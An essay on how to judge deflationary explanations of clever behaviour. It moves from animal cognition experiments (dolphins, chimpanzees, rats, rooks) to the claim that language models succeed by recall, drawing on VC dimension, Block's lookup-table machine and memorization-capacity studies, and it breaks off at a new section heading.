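Psychologists argued in much the same way about animals long before language models existed. Sceptics usually propose a simpler mechanism, associative learning, in which an animal comes to link two events, such as a bell and food, or an action and its outcome, such as pressing a lever and getting food. When an animal does something clever, a sceptic can usually think of an association that would have produced the same behaviour. Psychologists still disagree about when such a suggestion counts as an explanation.

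### Doubt as a stimulus

Metacognition is the ability to monitor one's own knowledge, for example by noticing that one has forgotten a name. In 1995, the psychologist J. David Smith and his colleagues looked for it in a dolphin. The dolphin had to make one response to a 2,100 Hz tone and another to any tone from 1,200 to 2,099 Hz. A third response let him skip the trial. He mostly skipped trials with tones near 2,085 Hz, where he could no longer tell high from low.

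The dolphin may have noticed that he was unsure, or he may have learned to avoid tones near 2,085 Hz because they brought him many errors and few rewards, which would not require him to be aware of any doubt. Smith replied that 2,085 Hz is only about a ninth of a semitone below the high tone, so no listener could pick it out as a distinct, unpleasant sound. If the dolphin could have recognised it that well, he would have known that it was low.

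Later experiments relied even less on any particular sight or sound. Macaques skipped trials when they could not judge whether two things were the same or different. Robert Hampton let monkeys decline memory tests, and they did so when they only faintly remembered what he had shown them. In such tests, a monkey can typically try for a large reward by answering correctly or take a smaller one for declining. Hampton (2019) concludes in a review that monkeys are sometimes metacognitive, and that some of this metacognition seems to involve introspection.

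Some defenders of associative learning responded by counting more things as stimuli. They suggested that an animal that can learn to avoid a red light might also learn to avoid difficulty or a faint memory. Smith and a colleague objected that this stretches associative learning so far that nobody can test it. To respond to difficulty as it would to a red light, an animal must first detect that the trial is difficult. It is hard to see how it could do this without in some way judging its own performance, which the associative explanation was supposed to make unnecessary.

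They proposed keeping the term for cases that resemble a simple sorting task. A person or animal sees boxes that vary in size and in the density of their dots, assigns each to one of two categories, and gets an immediate reward for a correct answer. People improve gradually and cannot explain how they do it. Animals' learning curves look much the same.

This definition makes it possible to be wrong about whether a behaviour is associative, but it doesn't rule out that a faint memory could work as a cue. A sceptic who thinks the memory does work as a cue should specify how its strength affects the monkey's choice, and what the monkey would do if an experimenter weakened the memory without changing anything else about the test.

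### A rule for every result

The dispute about whether chimpanzees understand what others can see raises the problem more sharply. Brian Hare and his colleagues let a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee into a room from opposite sides. Both could see one piece of food, but a barrier hid a second piece from the dominant. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* explains that the dominant will take all the food it can see. The subordinates went for the hidden piece. *Do chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) attribute preferences to virtual competitors?* (2025) interprets this as evidence that chimpanzees take into account what others see, as many researchers still do.

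Hare's group then varied what the dominant had seen earlier. Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk argued that a chimpanzee could cope with this using a rule about behaviour: a dominant that was present and facing the food will probably go after it, and one that was absent probably won't. *The Behaviour Reading Demon*, a set of lecture slides on the dispute, points out that this rule fails in the condition where the dominant saw where the food was first put but not where it was moved. The rule could refer to the food's latest position instead, but it would still need exceptions, such as one for food the dominant can smell.

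Derek Penn and Povinelli later suggested a different rule, that a chimpanzee should leave food alone if a dominant who is present has turned towards it. This rule avoids most of these difficulties because it no longer predicts what the dominant will do. However, they wrote the rule to match results they already had. The slides compare this to waiting until everyone has entered a room and then "predicting" the order in which they came in.

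The philosopher Robert Lurz gave a general reason why sceptics can always find such a rule. A chimpanzee cannot observe another's mind, so it can judge what a rival sees only from something observable, such as the direction the rival is facing. We might explain a chimpanzee's staying away from food by saying that it notices its rival facing the food and infers that the rival sees the food. A sceptic can drop the inference and say that the chimpanzee stays away because the rival is facing the food. Both hypotheses predict that the chimpanzee will stay away.

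Researchers can avoid this problem by letting an animal look through an unfamiliar barrier, then testing whether it can work out what someone else sees through it. The animal has had no chance to learn how others behave behind that barrier. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* (2024) reports that dogs did not use what they had seen to work this out. A sceptic would expect this failure, but dogs might also understand sight in familiar situations and be unable to extend that understanding to new barriers.

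### What a bathroom scale can't detect

The sceptics concluded that the results are no evidence for mindreading (attributing mental states to others), because their own rules fit the results equally well. Halina (2015), in *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology*, replied that fitting the results is not enough. Suppose a scale reads 50 kg for a runner both before and after a marathon. The readings fit both the claim that the runner lost no more than 5 kg and the claim that the runner lost no more than half a kilogram. But if the scale only registers changes of a kilogram or more, the readings support only the first claim, because the scale would still have shown 50 kg if the runner had lost 800 grams.

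Halina argues that the chimpanzee experiments are like this scale. If the subordinates had ignored the barrier, that would have counted against mindreading but not against behaviour reading, the hypothesis that chimpanzees rely on a collection of rules about behaviour. A sceptic could have chosen rules that would lead chimpanzees to ignore the barrier. Indeed, sceptics cite negative results as support. The experiments therefore test mindreading severely, in Mayo's sense, but not behaviour reading.

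A sceptic's suggestion can still reveal a flaw in an experiment, but Halina thinks it should have some independent support before researchers spend time and money ruling it out. Her example is Hare's early experiments, in which the dominant chimpanzee could go for the food it had seen and may simply have frightened the subordinate away from it. Psychologists already knew how subordinate chimpanzees react to dominants, so this explanation was worth checking. An unspecified inborn rule that nobody has observed anywhere else lacks that kind of support.

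Halina's argument works better against behaviour reading than in favour of mindreading. The experiments severely test mindreading only if chimpanzees that could not read minds would probably have chosen differently, but chimpanzees following Lurz's matching rule would have made the same choice. Halina answers that the mindreading hypothesis has made many correct predictions, which would be an unlikely coincidence if the hypothesis were false. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks the chimpanzees chose at random or from some unrelated habit, but it is weaker against a rule that makes the same predictions. We would need some reason to think that chimpanzees do or don't have the rule. Halina also accepts that journals' reluctance to publish negative results is a legitimate worry, since a run of successes is less impressive if the failures went unpublished.

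### Associations that make predictions

Some associative explanations have independent support, and some predict results that their rivals do not. Heyes (2012) gives an example in *Simple minds*, from a study by Victoria Horner and her colleagues. Six female chimpanzees each chose between tokens of two colours in a bucket. One colour brought a slice of banana for the chooser alone, and the other brought one each for the chooser and a partner next door. The chimpanzees preferred the second colour when they had a partner, and chose at random when they did not. Horner's group took this as evidence that chimpanzees are sensitive to the needs of others.

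Heyes noticed that the banana was wrapped in paper that rustled loudly. Each chimpanzee heard rustling just before she ate, so she might have come to like the sound, as Pavlov's dogs came to respond to a bell. Choosing food for two produced twice as much rustling. When there was no partner, neither colour led to a second rustle, which would explain why the preference disappeared.

Heyes proposed this explanation after seeing the results, but she named a specific cue rather than just claiming there must have been one, and she relied on a kind of learning already known to be widespread. She also derived different predictions from the two explanations. If chimpanzees care about their partners' needs, they might be more generous to relatives and friends, but if they like rustling, the partner's identity shouldn't matter. Horner's group had found no effect of kinship or friendship, which favours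 the rustling account, though Heyes adds that their measure may have been too crude to detect small differences. She suggested a further test, in which the chooser hears the rustling next door but can see that her partner gets no food. If the sound is the reward, the chooser should keep picking the colour that produces it, but if she wants to feed her partner, she should stop.

Heyes thinks that psychologists should always consider associative learning but should not prefer it by default when another explanation fits the evidence equally well. Dwyer and Burgess (2011), in *Rational Accounts of Animal Behaviour?*, follow Morgan's canon and prefer the associative explanation in such cases. They discuss three experiments on rats, one of which had seemed to show that rats reason about causes.

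In that experiment, by Aaron Blaisdell and colleagues, rats learned that a light came before a tone and, separately, that the same light came before food. When they later heard the tone on its own, they checked the food trough. They checked it less if they had caused the tone by pressing a lever. People reason like this when they take a doorbell's chime as a sign of a visitor, unless they pressed the bell themselves.

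Dwyer, Starns and Honey (2009), in *"Causal reasoning" in rats*, had proposed a simpler account, that a rat busy with the lever has less time for the trough. If so, the rats should visit the trough less in conditions where they press the lever more. Dwyer and his colleagues repeated the experiment, recorded lever presses during the tone, and found this pattern. But they could not reproduce a crucial contrast in Blaisdell's results, in which causing the sound made a difference only if the light had linked it to food, and not if the rats had heard it together with food. Their experiment therefore could not show whether competition between lever pressing and trough visits explained that contrast.

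Bowers and Timberlake (2018), in *Causal reasoning in rats' behaviour systems*, ran a more detailed version with 20 rats. They recorded behaviour continuously and analysed it in two-second periods, instead of the ten-second periods used in earlier studies. As before, rats that caused the tone visited the trough less while it sounded. But these rats had visited the trough more than the others just before they pressed the lever, which neither explanation had predicted. Competition between the responses also could not explain the size of the drop. One version of that explanation fit the data only if the lever delayed a rat by 14 seconds, although the trough was within reach.

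Bowers and Timberlake proposed a third explanation, that a hungry rat tends to search likely places first and then seize something about the size of its prey. Pressing the lever belongs to the second stage, so visits to the trough should rise and then fall before the press, as they did. Their model had more adjustable parameters than the others, but it still scored better after Akaike's penalty for them. The rise before the press is better evidence than the close fit, because the model would have predicted it under a wide range of parameter values.

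The simple account of the lever was therefore wrong, or at least badly incomplete, and psychologists know this only because the account was specific enough to test. The causal account did no better in this experiment. If psychologists had accepted the simple account by default, as Dwyer and Burgess recommend, they would have been mistaken.

Dwyer and Burgess's second case is a stronger example of an associative explanation. Rats learned that pressing a lever earned food when either of two lights was on, but not when both were. With one light on, they pressed less when the other bulb was covered than when they could see it was unlit, as though they were unsure about the hidden bulb. Dwyer and Burgess suggested that the sight of an unlit bulb had become part of the signal for food, so covering the bulb removed part of the signal. They added this assumption to a standard model of learning, kept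 its default parameters, and obtained the same drop in pressing.

In another version of the task, only the two lights together signalled food, and covering a bulb made little difference. To explain this, Dwyer and Burgess assumed that the rats learned this version differently. They anticipated the objection that they had made this up after the fact, and replied that their opponents had assumed the same and that animals typically learn this version more easily. Both points give the assumption some support beyond the result it was meant to explain.

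In the third case, rats seemed to enjoy sugar water more when they had worked harder for it. Dwyer and Burgess offer two lower explanations. The sugar water may have seemed better by contrast with the unpleasant work, or the rats' taste receptors may have had longer to recover between drinks. They admit that the experiments cannot distinguish between the two. Each is a reason to doubt that rats justify their efforts to themselves as people do, but neither has been shown to be correct.

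Beckers and colleagues, in *Reasoning versus association*, doubt that a general principle will settle such disputes, whether Morgan's canon or a preference for predictions over after-the-fact explanations. They urge opponents to work out exactly where they disagree and design experiments together. The history of the lever experiment partly supports them, since neither principle would have revealed what the rats were doing before they pressed the lever.

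### When association can learn almost anything

Another difficulty arises when the lower mechanism is powerful. *Unlimited Associative Learning as a Null Hypothesis* (Halina, 2022) illustrates this with an experiment on rooks, birds of the crow family. Amanda Seed and her colleagues gave eight rooks a transparent tube with food inside. The tube had a trap on one side that caught the food and a similar-looking but harmless decoy on the other. In one design, the food slid over the top of the decoy. In the other, it fell through the decoy to where the bird could get it. Four birds started with each design.

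Seven of the eight birds learned to get the food, and all seven then succeeded with the other design, so they had evidently learned more than a trick that worked for one decoy. But the working trap had a black disc at the bottom in both designs, so they might have learned to avoid the disc. Seed's group therefore made two more tubes without that trap, in which the former decoys now trapped the food. No single visual cue was enough to solve both new tubes. One of the seven birds, Guillem, solved both. The researchers suggested tentatively that he might have understood how the tubes worked, and that the other six probably had not.

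These tests are well designed and rule out the simplest associations. But Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka have described a much more powerful form of learning by association, which they call unlimited associative learning. An animal capable of it can learn about new combinations of stimuli and actions, link events that are separated in time, and build new associations on old ones. Ginsburg and Jablonka think nearly all vertebrates can do this, along with some arthropods and some molluscs, such as octopuses.

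An animal that can associate almost anything with anything needs a way to ignore irrelevant coincidences. In Ginsburg and Jablonka's account, it builds an internal model that predicts what it will sense next. When a prediction fails, the animal revises the model, giving more weight to errors it estimates to be reliable. Young crows and ravens spend much of their time handling objects. They repeatedly find that solid things do not pass through each other and that unsupported things fall, whereas the colour of a barrier helps them predict very little. Halina points out that a rook that learns this way should learn these regularities more easily than a rule about black discs. It could then use them on a tube it had never seen, as Guillem seemed to do.

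On this view, the failure of the other six birds is the surprising result. Seed's group thought such failures might occur because the apparatus is so unlike anything in a bird's normal life. That may be true, but defenders of causal reasoning could give the same explanation, and then both hypotheses would fit the birds that passed and the birds that didn't.

An explanation based on powerful associative learning can still be tested. It implies, for example, that a rook raised without loose objects to handle should do worse with the tubes. *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour* (Enquist, Lind and Ghirlanda, 2016) presents an explicit associative model that can learn the best behaviour in a wide range of situations, so other researchers can run it on a particular task and see whether it fails. *What can associative learning do for planning?* (2018) notes the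 irony that artificial intelligence researchers credit associative learning with beating masters at the board game Go, while many students of animal behaviour consider it too crude to explain flexibility in apes.

The more an associative learner can do, the less it means to call its success "only" association. An animal that has learned how solid objects behave, and uses that knowledge to solve new problems, has much of what people mean by causal reasoning.

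### Looking at mistakes

Halina recommends giving up the attempt to rule out unlimited associative learning with harder tests. Psychologists often call associative learning the "null hypothesis", which they have to reject before crediting an animal with anything more. In statistics, a null hypothesis is typically that there is no effect, for example that a drug makes no difference. But associative learning is a claim about what causes an animal's behaviour, so it needs evidence as much as other explanations do.

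Halina accepts that there can be such evidence. If an animal's relatives are known to learn in a certain way, the animal probably does too, and this might make unlimited associative learning a more likely explanation of rooks' behaviour than causal reasoning. Other explanations are also possible. Alex Taylor and his colleagues warn against what they call the "not-A-then-B error", in which researchers rule out simple association and conclude that an animal thinks like a human.

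She favours their alternative, signature testing, which considers the pattern of an animal's errors, biases and limits as well as whether it succeeds. Two animals can pass the same test by different means, but if they use the same mechanism, they should tend to make similar mistakes. This approach could test a suggestion by Seed's group that Guillem may have understood that solid objects block one another but not have understood gravity. Young children seem able to have one kind of knowledge without the other. If the suggestion is right, Guillem should do well on new puzzles that depend on solid barriers and badly on those that depend on what falls.

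## Whether an endlessly adjustable low mechanism is an infinitely complex theory

Recall looks like a simple explanation because it is a single, familiar process. But someone who explains forty surprising answers by recall has to suppose that the model stored forty suitable texts, and the word "recall" gives no idea what they were. This invites the charge that the explanation only looks simple, and would be infinitely complex if anyone wrote it out in full. The argument goes like this:

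1. The claim that a model succeeds by recall, association or cues names a kind of mechanism but not its contents, meaning the particular texts, links or cues involved.
2. Each surprising result requires a new assumption about those contents.
3. The assumptions do not follow from one another.
4. So the full theory grows with every result and has no upper limit, however simple the mechanism looks.

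The phrase "pattern matching" alone doesn't specify which patterns the model matched, but other deflationary explanations are more specific. Heyes named the rustling paper, and Spiesberger and colleagues could point to the ZebraLogic questions in Olmo 3's training data. The claim that a model "reasoned it out" is as incomplete as "pattern matching", since it doesn't specify which rules the model applied. Still, a reasoning procedure can be short and cover any number of cases, whereas a store of answers has to grow with the cases it covers. The brute-force program for the dove puzzle would solve a thousand variants with the same few lines.

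A new result requires a new assumption only if the mechanism handles one case at a time. A stored answer to 17 + 25, for example, doesn't help with 17 + 26. But a model that lowers the usual answer whenever a puzzle mentions a helpful object could get hundreds of puzzles right, and a sceptic who explains all those results by that one cue has made only one assumption. Someone who thinks the model reasons can also add an assumption for every result, by attributing one failure to a misreading, the next to distraction and a third to losing track.

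The assumptions are not always independent either. Every problem in the Python test MBPP had a semantic duplicate in Olmo 3's training data, so anyone who had found duplicates of the first fifty would have been right to expect duplicates of the rest. Finding a source for one puzzle gives much less reason to expect a source for another when the puzzles are unrelated and were invented by different people after the model's training ended.

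Even if all three premises hold, the theory is finite, because a model takes in a limited number of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so there are only finitely many questions it could be asked and answers to explain. The problem is that the theory grows as fast as the list of results it explains. Mathematicians measure this with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given text. A short program can print the first million digits of π, but for a million coin tosses there is almost certainly no program much shorter than the list of tosses. Similarly, a theory with a separate assumption for every result takes as much space as the results themselves and doesn't predict the next one.

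### Long, flexible or empty

The phrase "infinitely complex" can refer to three different faults, and a theory may have any one of them without the others.

A complete list of a model's stored answers would be a very long theory, but it would make definite predictions. If the list has "seven" for the dove puzzle and the model answers "three", the list is wrong. Length does make a theory less plausible. For example, forty independent assumptions that are each 90% likely to be true have a 1.5% chance of all being true.

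A flexible theory can fit any results because part of it is adjustable. The theory may be very short, and it may make exact predictions once someone has fixed the adjustable part.

The claim that a model's output reflects learned regularities is short and true, but it is empty because it has nothing to adjust and rules nothing out. In *The Mimicry Trap*, Gilestro, a neurobiologist who studies insects, describes how people arrive at such a claim. They start out committed to the view that some kind of creature or machine cannot have an ability. When it does something that would count as evidence of the ability in anyone else, they reclassify what it did as imitation, contamination or surface patterning. Gilestro accepts that any single reclassification may be correct. The fault is being ready to reclassify whatever happens, which turns a hypothesis into a stipulation.

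The complaint that recall is "infinitely complex" is mostly about flexibility, and statisticians have an exact way to measure that.

### One number that can store any list of answers

Suppose a theory consists of a family of rules, each of which labels points plus or minus. The family shatters a set of points if, for every possible labeling of those points, at least one rule in the family produces all the same labels. The family's Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the size of the largest set it can shatter.

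Straight lines on a sheet of paper are the usual example. If three points do not lie in a row, then for each of the eight ways to label them plus or minus, some line has all the pluses on one side and all the minuses on the other. No set of four points can be separated like this under every labeling. With the corners of a square, for instance, no line can separate one diagonal pair from the other. The VC dimension of straight lines is therefore three.

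The number matters because it determines how much a good fit is worth. Suppose a rule from a family with VC dimension h makes errors at the rate R<sub>train</sub> on l cases, drawn independently from some source. Burges (1998), in *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition*, gives the standard bound on its error rate R for further cases from that source, which holds with probability 1 − η:

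R ≤ R<sub>train</sub> + √[(h(ln(2l/h) + 1) − ln(η/4)) / l]

Straight lines have a VC dimension of 3. If one sorts 10,000 points perfectly, then with 95% probability it will get at most about 6% of new points wrong. A family with a VC dimension of 1,000 could achieve the same perfect fit, but the bound would only guarantee an error rate below 63%. Above a VC dimension of about 3,700, it guarantees nothing. So someone can choose a rule after seeing all the data and still have good reason to trust it, provided that they chose from a narrow enough family. This agrees with the modern defence of prediction, on which whether a theory came before the data matters only as a sign of something else that makes the theory trustworthy.

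Popper had a similar measure, the dimension of a theory, which he defined as the number d such that no d observations could refute the theory but some d + 1 observations could. Corfield, Schölkopf and Vapnik (2009), in *Falsificationism and Statistical Learning Theory*, compare the two measures and find that they differ even for straight lines. Three points in a row, labelled plus, minus, plus, refute the claim that a line separates the labels, so Popper's dimension is two. The VC dimension is three because a line can separate some sets of three points however they are labelled, whereas Popper's dimension would be three only if this held for every set of three.

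They offer two explanations. Popper may have been careless, since he gave the theory that planets move in ellipses a dimension of five, although three positions in a straight line would already refute it. Or he may have been interested in how scientists search for the observation that would most damage a theory, whereas statistical learning theory usually assumes that data arrive passively and that future cases will resemble past ones. In the dispute about language models, the VC dimension is the right measure for deciding how impressed to be by an explanation that fits all the results so far. Popper's is closer to what researchers do when they design an awkward puzzle.

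Popper also thought that a theory's testability depended on how many adjustable parameters it had, and he counted sine curves as simple. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) calls this a trap that classical statistics sometimes falls into as well. A well-known counterexample, which Burges credits to E. Levin and J. S. Denker, has a single parameter, ω:

f(x) = sign(sin(ωx))

The rule labels a point x plus if the sine of ωx is positive, and minus otherwise. Take the points x<sub>i</sub> = 10<sup>−i</sup>, which are 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, and give each one any label y<sub>i</sub>, either +1 or −1. Then this value of ω reproduces every label:

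ω = π(1 + Σ (1 − y<sub>i</sub>)10<sup>i</sup>/2)

With two points there are four possible labellings:

| Label of 0.1 | Label of 0.01 | ω | ωx at 0.1 | ωx at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | π | 0.1π, sine positive | 0.01π, sine positive |
| − | + | 11π | 1.1π, sine negative | 0.11π, sine positive |
| + | − | 101π | 10.1π, sine positive | 1.01π, sine negative |
| − | − | 111π | 11.1π, sine negative | 1.11π, sine negative |

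Each digit of ω/π except the final 1 records one label, with 1 for minus and 0 for plus. Multiplying by 0.1 or 0.01 moves the decimal point until the digit for that label is in the units place. The digits to its left add an even multiple of π, which doesn't change the sine. The digits to its right add a small fraction of π, too little to change the sign. So a units digit of 1 puts the angle just past π, where the sine is negative, and a 0 puts it just above zero, where the sine is positive. MLweb's *Function classes with infinite VC-dimension* gives the proof for any number of points. Because the number of points has no limit, the VC dimension of this one-parameter family is infinite.

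The sine rule has one parameter and a straight line has two, so by parameter count the sine rule is simpler. But its parameter is a lookup table written as one long number. Fitting a hundred points takes a value of ω/π with up to 101 digits. Fitting the first two points perfectly also does nothing to predict the third. If the first two labels are minus and plus, ω = 11π and ω = 1,011π both fit them, but 11π makes the third point, 0.001, a plus and 1,011π makes it a minus.

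A sceptic can use recall in the same way. "The model succeeds when its corpus contained something close enough" is one sentence with one adjustable part, the contents of the corpus. If the sceptic can decide separately for each puzzle whether the corpus had something close enough, those decisions play the same role as the digits of ω. Stating the contents then makes the theory as long as the list of results. Leaving them unspecified makes the theory compatible with any list, so it cannot predict the answer to even one puzzle, just as an unspecified ω cannot predict the label of even one point.

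An endlessly adjustable mechanism is infinite in the sense that its capacity to fit results is unlimited, though each fitted version is finite.

Infinite flexibility does not always make a theory unfalsifiable, however. Corfield and colleagues write that the sine rule shatters any finite set of points on the line, but this claim is too strong. Burges shows that the rule cannot give the points 1, 2, 3 and 4 the labels plus, plus, minus, plus. The first two labels force the angle at 1, ignoring whole turns, to lie between 0 and π/2. The minus at 3 then requires that angle to be at least π/3. The angle at 4 therefore lies between 4π/3 and 2π, where the sine is negative, so the rule labels 4 minus instead of plus.

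*The Combinatorics of Falsification and Hypothesis Testing* (2022) gives a still simpler example, a family of hypotheses that can label the odd numbers in any way but must all match on the even numbers. The family's VC dimension is infinite, yet one unexpected label on an even number refutes every hypothesis in it.

A recall hypothesis that leaves open what the training corpus contained can fit even more results than either example. For any set of puzzles and any pattern of right and wrong answers, one can imagine a corpus that would have produced that pattern. So no set of puzzles can show a limit on what the hypothesis fits, as the four awkward points did earlier, and some restriction has to come from outside the hypothesis.

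One possible restriction is to fix the contents and the measure of similarity in advance. Burges discusses the nearest-neighbour method, which gives each new case the label of the most similar stored case. This is a reasonable small-scale example of what Kambhampati calls approximate retrieval. Its VC dimension is infinite because it can store any labels, yet it often works well on new cases. Once the stored cases and the measure of similarity are fixed, it also gives a definite answer to every new question. So infinite capacity doesn't prove that a mechanism is bad or that a language model lacks that mechanism. It only means that a good fit to known results is weak evidence for the mechanism until its contents are fixed.

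The other restriction is the size of the memory. Burges imagines a "notebook classifier" that writes down the answers to m cases and gives the same answer to everything else. Its VC dimension is only m. More generally, a classifier with B bits of memory has 2<sup>B</sup> possible memory states. Shattering n cases takes at least 2<sup>n</sup> states, so the classifier can shatter at most B cases. A recall hypothesis with a realistic memory limit is therefore not infinitely flexible, and can turn out to be false.

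### What a lookup table would have to hold

The most extreme version of recall is Ned Block's conversation machine. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block imagines a team that lists every possible hour-long typed conversation in which at least one party's contributions are sensible. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the person replies, it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. The machine could talk sensibly about anything for an hour, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the team did all the thinking beforehand.

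Block wanted to show that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour, as well as on whether the behaviour is sensible. He makes the same point with the example of a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves on to the other. The man's games are brilliant, but we can learn nothing from them about his own ability at chess.

Block considered the objection that nobody could build the conversation machine. If there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful sentences of 20 words, and an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are 10<sup>1500</sup> possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He answered that he was attacking a definition of intelligence, so the machine only had to be logically possible. That is a good answer for his purposes. But the claim that an existing language model works like this is about a physical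 object, so the number of possible conversations does matter.

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and receives inputs of 100 tokens, about the length of this paragraph. There are 50,000<sup>100</sup> such inputs, or roughly 10<sup>470</sup>. Most are gibberish, and a table could leave those out. But even if only ten tokens made sense at each position, the table would need 10<sup>100</sup> entries, or about 10<sup>30</sup> if only two did.

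Addition is a more modest example. There are 10<sup>10</sup> ten-digit numbers, counting those with leading zeros, so a table of the sums of all pairs needs 10<sup>20</sup> entries. Each sum takes about 34 bits, so the table takes about 3.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model can store by training small models on random sequences. Each sequence had 64 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits of information and no pattern that would help with any other sequence. They calculated how many bits it took to write down the training data with and without the trained model's help, and counted the saving as memory. As they added more sequences, the total memory rose and then levelled off.

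Capacity leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter (another name for a weight). The average over all model sizes was 3.51 bits for parameters stored in 16 bits and 3.83 for parameters stored in 32, so doubling the precision added only 9%. These models had at most about 20 million parameters, and training may not have found the best settings, so the researchers regard their figure as a lower bound on capacity.

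Other estimates differ. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarises earlier work as a range of 2 to 4 bits, with the lower figure coming from a study of invented biographies. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the approach of Morris and colleagues with random labels and a different family of models, and found about 0.8 bits. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* that earlier studies underestimated capacity by training models too briefly and not tuning each one carefully. In their experiments, the width a model needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of random facts it had to learn. But they tested at most 49,920 facts, and their parameter count leaves out the table that holds a list of numbers for each word, which also grew with the data.

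The argument against pure lookup does not depend on who is right, because a parameter stored in 16 bits cannot hold more than 16 bits. A model with a trillion such parameters can therefore hold at most 1.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> bits. The addition table is about 200 million times too big for that limit, and about a billion times too big if each parameter holds 3.6 bits.

This gives us a severe test of pure lookup. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the trillion-parameter model could store about 10<sup>11</sup> of the 10<sup>20</sup> sums, so the chance that it has stored the sum of two random ten-digit numbers is about one in a billion. A few correct answers to such problems would rule out a plain table of sums. The training corpus could not have supplied the table either. Morris and colleagues mention a recent model trained on 15 trillion tokens. Even if that corpus had consisted entirely of addition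 problems, at 15 tokens each, it would have covered only one sum in a hundred million.

We can see from the same numbers that a theory and the mechanism it describes can differ enormously in size. "The model has a table of all ten-digit sums" is a short but complete theory, because anyone can work out what the table contains. It fails because the table would be too large to fit in the model.

A table can be compressed only if its entries have something in common, and the shortest description of a table of sums is a rule for adding. The method children learn at school is itself a table of 100 single-digit sums and a rule for carrying. A model that had compressed its table that far would be doing addition, even if a sceptic might describe it as storing a compressed table.

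A model might also fall somewhere in between, getting the last digit of a sum from the last digits of the two numbers and estimating the size of the answer from their leading digits. These two rules would take up very little memory. Asked for 4,738,291,056 + 2,915,604,387, the model would produce a number around 7.6 billion that ends in 3 and is probably wrong in the middle digits. This deflationary explanation avoids the dilemma because its rules are explicit and short, and they predict particular mistakes.

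Limits on memory rule out only the hypothesis that models answer everything by lookup. They do not count against compressed heuristics of this sort, some of which researchers have found inside real models, or against the recall of particular answers, since a trillion-parameter model has plenty of room for the ZebraLogic questions. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) propose treating the lookup hypothesis as a null hypothesis, much as psychologists have used Morgan's canon, and then looking for evidence to refute it. It works as the foil they intended for developing a subtler view. But few sceptics believe that models are literally lookup tables, so refuting the hypothesis tells us little, as with Trott's experiment with the anvil and the feather.

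There is direct evidence that models share information between examples instead of storing each one separately. When Basareh and colleagues included relations that hold in both directions, as marriage does, their models could learn more facts for their size, because one half of each pair implies the other. Morris and colleagues trained models on ordinary web text. A model's predictions for unseen text got worse as the amount of training text approached the model's capacity, then improved rapidly once it exceeded that capacity. One theory they mention is that a model with a full memory has to use the same information for many passages. With enough training text, the models completed passages from their training hardly more often than unseen ones. So even a word-for-word completion does not prove that a model stored the passage.

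Morris and colleagues call this generalisation, a term that covers both learning that "thank you very" usually precedes "much" and learning to add. Block warns against inferring that a system is intelligent just because it isn't a lookup table. He describes a computer that predicts everything you would type by calculating the path of every particle in your body. It stores no replies, and it can keep going indefinitely by solving the same equations. Yet Block suspects that it isn't intelligent, because it is doing physics even when you are doing philosophy. Others may well disagree about that machine, but memory limits can't establish whether a compact mechanism reasons.

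### "It was trained this way on that corpus"

The sceptic's best reply to the charge of endless adjustment is that they don't have to invent the mechanism's contents. The developers trained the model by a known method on a particular body of text, and whatever it learned came from there. This description is short, and it was true before anyone asked the model a question, so nobody can have adjusted it to fit the answers.

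Much of this is right. The description isn't ad hoc. It is short only because it refers to a corpus that may fill several terabytes, but a theory may surely refer to something that exists instead of copying it out. If the corpus is public, other people can search it. In principle the description even determines what the model will do, because anyone with the same data, code, random settings and computers could retrain the model and see how it answers.

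However, the description would be equally true if the model had learned to reason. A model that works out the dove puzzle and a model that retrieves the answer were both trained by some method on some corpus. The fact that developers trained the model in this way is equally probable under both hypotheses, so it favours neither. The description's brevity doesn't favour recall either, because both hypotheses can use the same description. To explain the answer by recall, the sceptic has to add that training produced a store of answers and not a procedure, which is the claim in dispute. Similarly, we might know which school a student attended and which books she read without knowing whether she understood them or had found the answer key.

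Researchers have seen training produce both memorisation and a general method. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which neural networks learned randomly assigned labels for huge numbers of examples. The labels followed no principle, so the networks must have memorised them. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes an experiment by Neel Nanda and colleagues in which a small network learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks, where 9 + 5 makes 2. At first the network got every sum in its training data right but did badly on sums it had not seen. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it did well on those too. The training data, the method and the goal of predicting the right answer stayed the same throughout, so "It was trained to predict answers to these sums" was true of the network both when it had only memorised the answers and when it could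 add.

A sceptic could still argue that training usually produces shortcuts because shortcuts are easier to learn. That would be a real hypothesis about training, and evidence such as the skin-lesion network supports it in some cases. The sceptic would need to specify which tasks and what kind of training the hypothesis covers, and it could be true of photographs of moles but false of arithmetic.

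The argument from training often takes the form "it only predicts the next token", which is the redescription fallacy. Millière and Buckner point out that this argument ignores post-training and treats the goal that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does. The goal determines how training scores each guess, but not how the model arrives at it. Suppose the next token is the answer to a new river puzzle. A model could predict it by finding a copy, following a cue or working out the crossings, and training rewards all three equally if they produce the right token.

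Goldstein and Levinstein argue that a model trained to predict the words of a physics textbook would do better if it represented some physics internally, so representing the world could be a means of predicting text rather than an alternative to it. This argument shows only that such representations could be useful, not that training produced them. Wheels might be useful to animals too, but that doesn't show that animals have them.

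People who credit models with reasoning sometimes make the reverse inference, that reasoning models must have learned to reason because developers reward them for correct answers. But this training rewards any method that produces correct answers, including recalling them from memory.

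## Testing models on altered and invented tasks

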